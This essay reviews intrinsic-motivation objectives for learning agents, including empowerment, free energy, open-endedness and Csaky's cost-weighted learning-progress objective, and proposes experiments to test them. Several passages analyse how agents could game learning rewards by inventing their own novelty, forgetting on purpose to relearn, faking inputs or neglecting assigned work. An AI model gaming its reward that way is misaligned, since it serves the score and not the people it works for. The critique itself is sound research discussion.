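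Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, found that predictive information can behave in three ways as observations accumulate. It stays finite if the series follows a simple repeating pattern. It grows logarithmically if there is a fixed number of unknown quantities to learn. For a single unknown, such as the bias of a coin, four times as many flips add only about one bit. It can grow as a power of time if the agent has to learn something with unlimited detail, such as a smooth curve of unknown shape. If the source keeps producing new randomness, predictive information's share of all the information observed shrinks toward zero. A small agent can therefore discard nearly everything it sees from such a source, but the part worth keeping may still outgrow its memory.

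As a goal, predictive information favours experience that is rich but predictable, as interactivity is meant to. But it too can stay high for an agent that watches a looping tape and has nothing left to learn. Bialek and colleagues proposed it as a measure of complexity, not a goal for agents.

The definition of predictive information also ignores limits on computing. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit key has 256 bits of predictive information, because a long record of the output determines the key. No practical agent could use any of those bits, so epiplexity leaves them out.

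*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, states it as

$$\mathcal{E}_k(s) = \max_{p(\mathbf{a})}\, I(\mathbf{a};\, o \mid s),$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is a sequence of $k$ actions that starts in state $s$, $p(\mathbf{a})$ is the probability that the agent chooses it, and $o$ is the observation that follows. Empowerment is thus the most information that the actions can carry into the observation. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

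Suppose an agent on a grid can see its position and can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. In open space it can reach 13 squares in two steps, which gives it an empowerment of about 3.7 bits. In a corner it can reach only six, which gives about 2.6 bits, and in a locked cell one square wide its empowerment is zero. Empowerment thus gives an agent a reason to stay mobile and undamaged even when it has no particular task. Random noise doesn't raise empowerment, because the agent's actions don't determine what it sees.

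But an agent's influence can be useless. If three key presses on a remote control select any of 1,000 television channels, the remote offers about 10 bits of empowerment, far more than two steps in open space. An agent that maximizes empowerment may also stay where it has the most options and never use them, even when it has nothing left to learn there. The title of one of the original papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, suggests treating empowerment as a default for an agent that has no more specific goal. Unused options are less of a problem if empowerment is only a default.

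It can in principle be calculated exactly with finite computing, but this soon becomes impractical. With five possible moves, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions. Csaky acknowledges that researchers may have to settle for loose approximations when observations are complicated.

### Free energy and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* almost reverses the idea of seeking surprise. It holds that living things act so as to keep their observations close to what they expect. If $o$ is an observation, $s$ is its hidden cause, $p$ is the agent's model, and $q$ is its current belief about the cause, then the free energy is

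$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\left[\ln \frac{q(s)}{p(o, s)}\right] = -\ln p(o) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the surprise of the observation. The second measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. An agent can reduce free energy by revising its beliefs or by acting to change what it observes.

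This helps a limited agent because calculating $p(o)$ exactly means summing over every possible hidden cause, whereas the agent can often calculate and reduce $F$ for a simple kind of belief $q$. It can then use $F$ to guide both perception and action without exact Bayesian reasoning.

The standard objection is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should stay in a dark, quiet room. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what the agent expects. An animal's model includes food, warmth and movement, so starving in the dark would be very surprising to it.

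The reply works only if some expectations don't change with experience. Suppose an agent has seen light 99 times and darkness once, so it expects light 99 percent of the time. Its surprise on entering a dark room is about 6.6 bits. If it simply counts what it sees, after 1,000 more dark moments it expects darkness 91 percent of the time, and its surprise falls to 0.14 bits. For surprise to drive the agent out, its expectation of light has to stay fixed whatever it observes. Such an expectation works like a preference, so the theory can answer the dark room problem, but only with a goal built into the model.

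Later versions choose actions by their *expected free energy*, which includes a bonus for learning about hidden causes. An agent might then leave the dark room to find out what is outside. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) compares two forms of curiosity in simulated mazes. Noise could mislead agents that sought prediction errors, but agents that sought changes in their beliefs about hidden states could resist it better. The learning bonus in expected free energy is close to the information gain of a knowledge-seeking agent, and it also disappears when there is nothing left to learn, so only the agent's built-in preferences then keep it from staying in the dark room.

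### Novel but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define an objective that should never run out. They consider a system that produces a series of items, such as designs or strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let $\ell(t, T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is *open-ended* for that observer if it meets two conditions:

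$$\text{novelty:}\quad \text{for all } t < T \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)],$$

$$\text{learnability:}\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)] \text{ for all } t < t' < T.$$

Agent-relative interactivity rewards experience that is hard for a frozen predictor to predict but easier for one that keeps learning. A good course of lessons is roughly like this. After lesson 5, a student can guess something about lesson 6 but almost nothing about lesson 50, which is much easier to anticipate after lesson 49.

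Neither kind of noisy television qualifies. One that always shows the same kind of static fails the novelty condition, because later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching a television to an arbitrary new kind of static, each channel is novel, but the old channels don't help predict the new ones.

Hughes and colleagues give the successive versions of the Go program AlphaGo as a positive example. Its moves surprised human experts, who improved by studying them and still lost to later versions. Another system, AdA, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. It was open-ended for only about a month of training, because the tasks and its network were not rich enough to keep producing anything new.

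Learnability also depends on the observer's memory. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading ever more advanced Wikipedia articles. When her memory is full, she starts to forget earlier articles. Once she has forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder to learn from. The series can therefore stop being open-ended for a limited observer even while new material keeps arriving. Hughes and colleagues suggest that human technology avoids this because people compress what they know into a form their collective memory can hold.

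The definition leaves what is worth learning to the observer, whose choice of error measure determines what counts as interesting. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers when the system is an AI. The learnability condition is very strict, since a single lesson that doesn't help with some later lesson violates it. The definition works better as a description of an ideal than as a reward, because it classifies a whole series and doesn't specify which item an agent should produce next.

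### Subtracting the cost of learning

None of these objectives makes the agent weigh what it learns against what the learning costs. Csaky's *Artificial Agency Program*, a working draft from February 2026, includes those costs in the objective. The agent maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\Big(r_t - \sum_{i=1}^{4} \lambda_i\, C_i(t)\Big)\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the improvement in the agent's predictions and the four costs $C_i(t)$ are for observing, acting, computing and maintaining memory. The factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later steps, and each $\lambda_i$ sets the price of one resource.

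Suppose an hour watching any of the three screens in the earlier example uses resources worth 3 units of progress to the agent. If the new pattern offers 8 units of progress in that hour, its net value is 5, while the noise and the learned pattern, which offer no progress, are both worth $-3$. When the new pattern offers fewer than 3 units an hour, the agent should stop watching. An agent with limited resources needs a rule like this because it can always find something else to learn by using more resources.

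But the objective also brings back the dark room problem. Once no remaining progress is worth the resources it takes, the best policy is to do as little as possible. Csaky gives two answers. Some agents cannot stop interacting with their world, so better prediction reduces their wasted effort even without a reward for learning. An agent might also use resources to get better sensors, more memory or new tools, which would give it more to learn. Both answers are plausible, but the second only postpones the problem unless the improvements remain worth the resources they take.

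Csaky calculates progress by comparing how well the predictor, before and after one update, predicts a short stretch of later observations. This takes far less computation than testing on the full history, as Schmidhuber does, but it doesn't penalize forgetting, so an agent could still gain by relearning the same two patterns if the progress outweighed the energy used. Another difficulty is that the theory doesn't determine how many bits of progress are worth a unit of energy. Csaky concedes that operations and tokens are imperfect measures of energy, and that prediction, empowerment and success at a task often diverge.

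The draft proposes experiments but reports none. In the first, an agent on a partly hidden grid would choose at each step whether to observe, act or think, and each choice would use part of its budget. Csaky predicts that an agent able to shift its budget among the three would do better than one with a fixed schedule.

### When the reward runs out

| Objective | Does it assume unlimited computing? | Does the reward run out once the agent has learned its world? |
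|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | No | Yes, unless the world contains noise |
| Compression progress | No, but it needs the full history | Yes |
| Information gain | Yes, in its universal form | Yes |
| Predictive information | Yes, for the exact quantity | No |
| Empowerment | No, but exact values soon become impractical | No |
| Free energy | No | No, because a good model keeps free energy low |
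| Open-endedness | No, but the observer must keep remembering more | Yes, because nothing is novel any more |
| Artificial Agency Program | No | Yes, and the costs remain |

The objectives whose rewards never run out are ones an agent can satisfy without learning anything. Prediction error in a noisy world is an example, since the agent keeps receiving reward after it has stopped learning. A reward for learning itself ends when there is nothing left to learn, but this may not be a problem for an agent whose world is always larger than it is.

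An agent smaller than its world is more likely to stop earning this reward because it has reached its own limits than because it has learned everything about the world. Its memory may be full, or the remaining patterns may be too hard for its predictor. Compression progress is then zero even though most of the world is still unknown. The agent cannot tell from the reward alone whether it has run out of things to learn or out of capacity, and more memory would help only in the second case.

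## Is learning new predictions a sound objective?

A reward for learning new predictions could serve three purposes. It could test which agents are good at learning. It could help an agent with some other goal, as solving puzzles might help an engineer. Or it could be the agent's only ultimate goal. An argument against one of these uses may not apply to the others. For example, passing driving tests would be a poor ultimate goal for a person, but the tests are still a good way to identify competent drivers.

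Lewandowski and colleagues use interactivity as a test and also suggest it as an *auxiliary objective*, an extra reward that encourages an agent to explore while it works on an ordinary task. Csaky goes further and makes learning progress the "single core objective of human and artificial agents".

### A test of a learner

Interactivity is attractive as a test because the agent produces its own material, so the test needs no dataset or environment and gets harder as the agent improves. It also avoids a fault that Kumar and colleagues find in the most common measure of continual learning, accuracy on old tasks, which penalizes even harmless forgetting.

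A good test of learning should give a low score to an agent that isn't learning, but the formal definition of interactivity doesn't. The agent that loops through 1,000 stored random bits scores nearly 1,000, even though it would output the same bits whatever happened around it. Its agent-relative score falls to zero once its predictor has learned the loop, so the agent-relative version is the better test.

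That version gives any agent with a frozen predictor a score of zero by definition. This is harmless in a test of continual learning, which may reasonably require agents to learn, but it means the objective can't serve as evidence that limited agents need to keep learning. Similarly, scoring factory robots by distance travelled would favour robots that never stood still, but it wouldn't show that the factory's work required constant movement. The looping agent supports this objection because it scores well under the formal definition, which involves no frozen predictor.

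We can discover that an agent needs to keep learning forever only if we start from an objective that doesn't mention learning and find that the best agent never stops learning. Kumar and colleagues' electricity example meets this standard, because the small agent relearns each season's rule only when doing so improves its price predictions.

#### Does a high score carry over?

A test is most useful if it predicts performance elsewhere. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent can learn any behaviour with no more interactivity than it can sustain. Taken literally, this is false for their best agents, which are deep linear networks. Suppose two lights turn on and off at random, and an agent should press a button when exactly one of them is on. The past doesn't help predict the lights, so this behaviour has almost no interactivity. But a deep linear network can't learn it, because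 no weighted sum of the inputs can be above a threshold when exactly one light is on and below it when neither or both are. A small ReLU network can learn the rule easily, yet the ReLU policies were the ones that failed in the experiment.

One could defend the weaker claim that a high score shows an agent can keep adapting without breaking down. This would be useful to know, since many networks lose this ability, but a high score would not show that the agent can represent the behaviour a task requires.

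Comparing scores across agents is also difficult, because each agent is scored against its own predictor. It is like grading students by how much they improve during a course, which gives the lowest grade to a student who knew everything at the start. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid most of this problem by giving every policy the same kind of linear predictor, but a general test would have to compare agents with different predictors.

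*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem with rewards for novelty. If a programmer rescales the reward within each batch of experience, an agent whose episodes differ by 1 percent can get the same rewards as one whose episodes differ by 50 percent. The rewards still rank the episodes, even as the agent explores less and less. A test that uses a relative score should therefore also include an absolute measure, such as how many different situations the agent has learned to predict.

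### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) gives the best theoretical argument that prediction helps with other goals. It proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not its designer gave it one.

In their setting, a simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, either at the next step or eventually. The agent may also have to achieve several simple goals in order, or choose between alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer. The *depth* $n$ is the greatest number of simple goals in a sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best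 possible chance.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often a button opens a door. We could ask the agent to press it 100 times and to commit in advance to one of two goals, that the door opens at most $k$ times or that it opens more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so the value of $k$ at which it changes its mind reveals roughly how often it expects the door to open. If the true probability of some result is $P$, the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

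$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals up to depth 101, and the door opens half the time, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.1. If the agent does as well on goals up to depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.01. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences.

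Rare events are an exception. If the door opens once in 1,000 presses, the bound at depth 101 allows an error of about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can be competent in this sense while knowing very little about unlikely events. An agent that pursues only immediate results may need no model. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose optimally even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

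They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. As they gave the agent more experience, it could handle longer sequences of goals, and the model they extracted from it became more accurate. This held even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

#### Does this support learning without end?

The theorem shows that a versatile agent needs predictions, but not that it must keep learning new ones. It assumes a finite world whose laws never change, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. The test world has 100 combinations of state and action, each with 20 possible next states, so a table of 2,000 probabilities describes it completely. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a later version, points out that an accurate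 model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective without further interaction. In such a world, an agent with enough memory could stop learning once it had learned the table.

Richens and colleagues say that some learning during the task will be necessary when an agent can't feasibly learn a model in advance. This is plausible for large worlds, but it isn't part of their theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to worlds that the agent sees only in part. This brings the theorem closer to an embedded agent's situation, but needing a model still doesn't mean that an agent must keep learning forever.

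The theorem implies that an agent smaller than its world must be bad at some goals, because a policy that handles every goal up to some depth contains a model of the whole environment, and the agent has no room for one. Its designer should therefore want it to learn the predictions that matter for the goals it has. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly says that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. A reward for any new prediction doesn't favor the relevant ones. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike curiosity based on information gain, interactivity does not aim at an accurate model of the world.

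### Exploring first and working later

Experiments can test whether learning for its own sake produces a useful model. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives in agents with the same basic learning system. The agents explored without a task and built a model from what they saw. The researchers then trained a policy for each task inside the model and measured how well it performed before the agent had practised the task.

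The objectives fell into three families. *Curiosity* rewards prediction errors, uncertainty or learning progress. *Entropy* rewards visits to unfamiliar states, and *competency* rewards actions with reliably different results, as empowerment does. Curiosity produced the most useful models overall. In a set of 25 simulated movement tasks, many of the agents did as well as agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax-Classic, the survival game, the best agent reached only 51 percent of the performance of agents trained on the task, and many of the entropy and competency objectives gave no benefit over random exploration.

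This is good evidence that a reward for learning can help with later tasks. It also shows that the choice of reward matters a great deal and a more refined reward isn't always better. In Craftax, plain prediction error did very well, even though it can reward an agent for watching a screen of random noise. In tasks that involved images and combinations of simpler skills, an objective called Never Give Up did best. It rewards both what is new in the current episode and what is new over the agent's lifetime.

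But exploration in these experiments ended after one million steps in the movement tasks and five million in Craftax. The results therefore support a period of curiosity before an agent starts its task. They provide little evidence about whether an agent should still seek new predictions after a billion steps, or about worlds too large for its model.

### Structure that is no use

An agent may learn something real about its world and still have learned the wrong thing. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) studies this problem with a measure called *learnable novelty*. Yanbo Zhang and Michael Levin introduced the measure in 2026 to turn epiplexity, the amount of structure a limited learner can extract, into something a network can maximize during training.

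In Vivekananda and colleagues' version, a network called an *encoder* turns each image into a list of numbers, and an *observer* tries to predict those numbers from the image. The observer consists of a fixed random network followed by a weighted sum, which it fits anew to each batch of images. The encoder's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \log_2(1 + \eta\, s_j^2),$$

where $s_j$ measures the strength of the fitted weights in one independent direction and $\eta$ is a constant. The score favours weights that spread evenly over many directions. If $\eta$ is 1 and the squared strengths have to add up to 4, two directions with 2 each score 1.58, while a single direction with 4 scores 1.16.

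A high score doesn't guarantee that an encoder is useful. Suppose each input consists of three fair coin flips, $t$, $a$ and $b$, and the task is to report $t$. An encoder that keeps $t$ and $a$ gets the same score as one that keeps $a$ and $b$, because each keeps two independent flips that the observer can predict. But only the first encoder allows perfect answers, because $a$ and $b$ carry no information about $t$ and so leave it to be guessed.

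A designer can break the tie by hiding $b$ from the observer, which cuts the second encoder's score to half of the first's. But hiding $t$ instead would favour the useless encoder, so the designer has to know which flip matters and can't learn this from the score.

The researchers then trained encoders on about 1.3 million photographs and tested how well a simple classifier could use their outputs to sort images into 1,000 categories.

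| Version | Classification accuracy | Reduction in observer's prediction error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Observer sees the whole image | 3.19% | not measured |
| Observer sees partly masked images | 7.02% | 18.56% |
| Masked images, relations between them and a score for predictability | 3.30% | 83.51% |

The most predictable encoder was less than half as accurate as the one that used masked images alone. All the accuracies are low, though well above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. The cause of the gap is uncertain because each version had only two training runs and the versions also prepared the images differently. The experiment tested networks that describe images, not agents that act. The example of the three coin flips supports the basic point more convincingly because it has no other explanation.

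Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity correlates with how well a learner handles unfamiliar kinds of data, which supports general learning. Similarly, a person who has learned many different things will usually find some of them useful in a new job. This is a good reason to value broad learning when future tasks are unknown, but a weaker one when the agent knows its task and has little memory to spare.

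### When learning competes with work

An auxiliary objective has to share the agent's time with the task. Suppose an agent adds the two rewards together,

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{learning}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on learning. Work pays 1 per step and provides nothing new to learn, while exploring pays nothing but earns 0.6 in learning reward. The agent leaves its work as soon as $0.6w$ exceeds 1, which happens when $w$ is above about 1.67. Lewandowski and colleagues do not discuss how to set this weight, and the problem affects any intrinsic reward that a designer adds to a task.

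The usual reply is that the learning reward fades. If it halves with every 100 steps of exploring, an agent with a weight of 2 that always takes the larger immediate reward goes back to work after about 26 steps. With a weight of 10, it explores for about 260 steps. Either way, the loss is temporary, and the agent may learn something that makes its work more productive. If 100 steps of exploring raise its reward for work from 1 to 1.2 per step, it recovers the reward it lost after 500 steps of work.

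*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) simulates such fading. An agent at a junction could consult a helpful cue or try a gate whose destination it didn't know. At first it kept trying the gate, which lowered its reward. As it learned where the gate led, its error fell from 0.83 to 0.18, it turned to the cue, and its reward recovered completely. But when the experimenters reset its beliefs about the gate after every trial, the agent kept trying it indefinitely.

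A limited agent may be in the second position, because it can keep earning reward by relearning what it had to overwrite. An agent that can invent its own patterns has a similar problem. In both cases, a weight above 1.67 could permanently keep the agent from its work.

The designer could make the weight on the learning reward very small, but then the agent might not explore even when exploring would increase its task reward. The right weight depends on how much the knowledge will raise future task reward, which differs from one subject to another. An agent that could calculate this wouldn't need a learning reward, but as Schmidhuber argued, a limited agent usually can't. The learning reward is therefore a rule of thumb, which can be useful without being right every time.

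Keller and colleagues avoid the conflict by training separate policies for exploration and for the task. The exploring policy gathers experience, and the task policy benefits from the resulting model. This works well in a simulator, where exploring uses only computing time, but a robot with one body still needs a way to choose which policy controls it.

### Learning as the only goal

Learning has an advantage as a final goal because an agent can pursue it in any world that contains something to learn, without a designer to hand out rewards. Csaky expects that agents with this goal would eventually develop mathematics and physics, because they would want to describe as much of their experience as possible in the shortest form. But an agent can earn a reward for learning in much easier ways.

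An agent can keep learning new predictions by creating its own novelty. In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, so it cannot learn anything about a world outside. They present this as an advantage, and for a test it is. But if learning new predictions were the final goal, an agent could achieve it by predicting only its own behavior, which would be a strange kind of success.

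Giving the agent an environment would not necessarily change this, because the definition counts errors in predicting the agent's own actions as well as its observations. If each action consists of 1,000 numbers and each observation of 10, and all the errors are about the same size, 99 percent of the score comes from the actions. The agent could largely ignore the world and keep inventing new movements. The designer could count only errors in predicting observations, but the agent could then rearrange pebbles in ever-changing patterns and watch the result, or fake its inputs.

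*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) suggests that novelty need not be a separate requirement, because an agent can keep making progress only if it keeps encountering information that its model has not yet captured. This is true, but the information only has to be new to the model in its current state, so it can include patterns the agent has just invented or facts it has forgotten.

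Agent-relative interactivity gives the agent a reason to forget, because it rewards acquiring knowledge but not having it. In the earlier example with a one-number predictor, the agent got its highest score by switching to an action that the predictor no longer expected. With a predictor that remembered the whole pattern, it would score zero. An agent that cared only about this score, and could choose its own predictor, might prefer the forgetful one. People who value learning rarely want this, since most want to have knowledge as well as acquire it. Someone might like to forget a favourite novel in order to read it again, but a doctor who forgot medicine to enjoy relearning it would defeat the purpose of studying it.

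Csaky's stated aim is closer to what people value. He writes that his true objective is to predict the entire hidden state of the environment, which nobody could achieve by playing with self-made patterns. His formula, however, measures progress in predicting observations. He hypothesizes that both kinds of prediction improve together if the agent can make its sensors good enough to lose no information about the world. An agent much smaller than its world can never meet this condition, because it can't take in enough information to determine the world's whole state. Progress in predicting observations may still bring it some knowledge of the world.

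He also proposes that better prediction and better control usually go together. This is likely for many tasks, such as flying, where a pilot who can predict the wind will usually do better. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as the movement of the planets, which astronomers can predict very well but cannot change.

The objective also leaves out other people's interests. Csaky wants AI to work as part of a larger system of people and tools, but the formula includes only the agent's learning and the resources it uses. An agent that followed it exactly would have a reason to help people only when doing so improved its predictions or saved resources. Learning may well be worth wanting for its own sake, but these objections count against making it the only goal, especially in the form of a score for improvement.

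### Experiments that could decide

The most direct experiment would check whether interactivity scores predict reward. Researchers could train many different agents, measure the interactivity each can sustain, and then measure its average reward in tasks that keep changing. Every agent would get the same predictor and the same amount of computation. The scores would have to predict reward better than simpler measures such as network size. Linear policies would be especially useful to test, because they do well on interactivity and should do badly on any task that requires a rule like the one for the two lights. If they earned the most reward on such tasks anyway, the counterexample would matter much less in practice than in theory.

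To test interactivity as an aid, researchers could add it to Keller and colleagues' comparison, giving one version of the agent the full score and another only the part that comes from predicting observations. If the first version spent its time on its own movements and built a worse model, self-made novelty would be a practical problem. The comparison should account for the computation needed to calculate the score, which is large for interactivity, and follow the agents for a long time. Keller and colleagues found that extra practice inside a fixed model could improve an agent's first attempts at Craftax but make it worse at adapting afterwards, so an early result could be misleading.

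Testing whether the reward for learning should ever end requires a different experiment. Researchers could give identical agents the same series of tasks and switch off the learning reward at different times, while letting them all keep learning from the tasks. If the agents that kept the learning reward earned more task reward in the long run, and the gap grew with the size of the world, this would be the first good evidence for seeking new predictions without end. If agents that had the learning reward only briefly did just as well, it would be useful mainly early in learning.

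Csaky says it would count against his hypothesis about prediction and control if agents became better at predicting but no better at controlling anything important, or if they gained control in ways that made their predictions worse. Because he states these conditions, the hypothesis is easier to test than most proposals of this kind. An experiment could show either result, but neither would establish what an agent should ultimately want, because people would still have to judge whether what an agent does with a given goal is worth doing.
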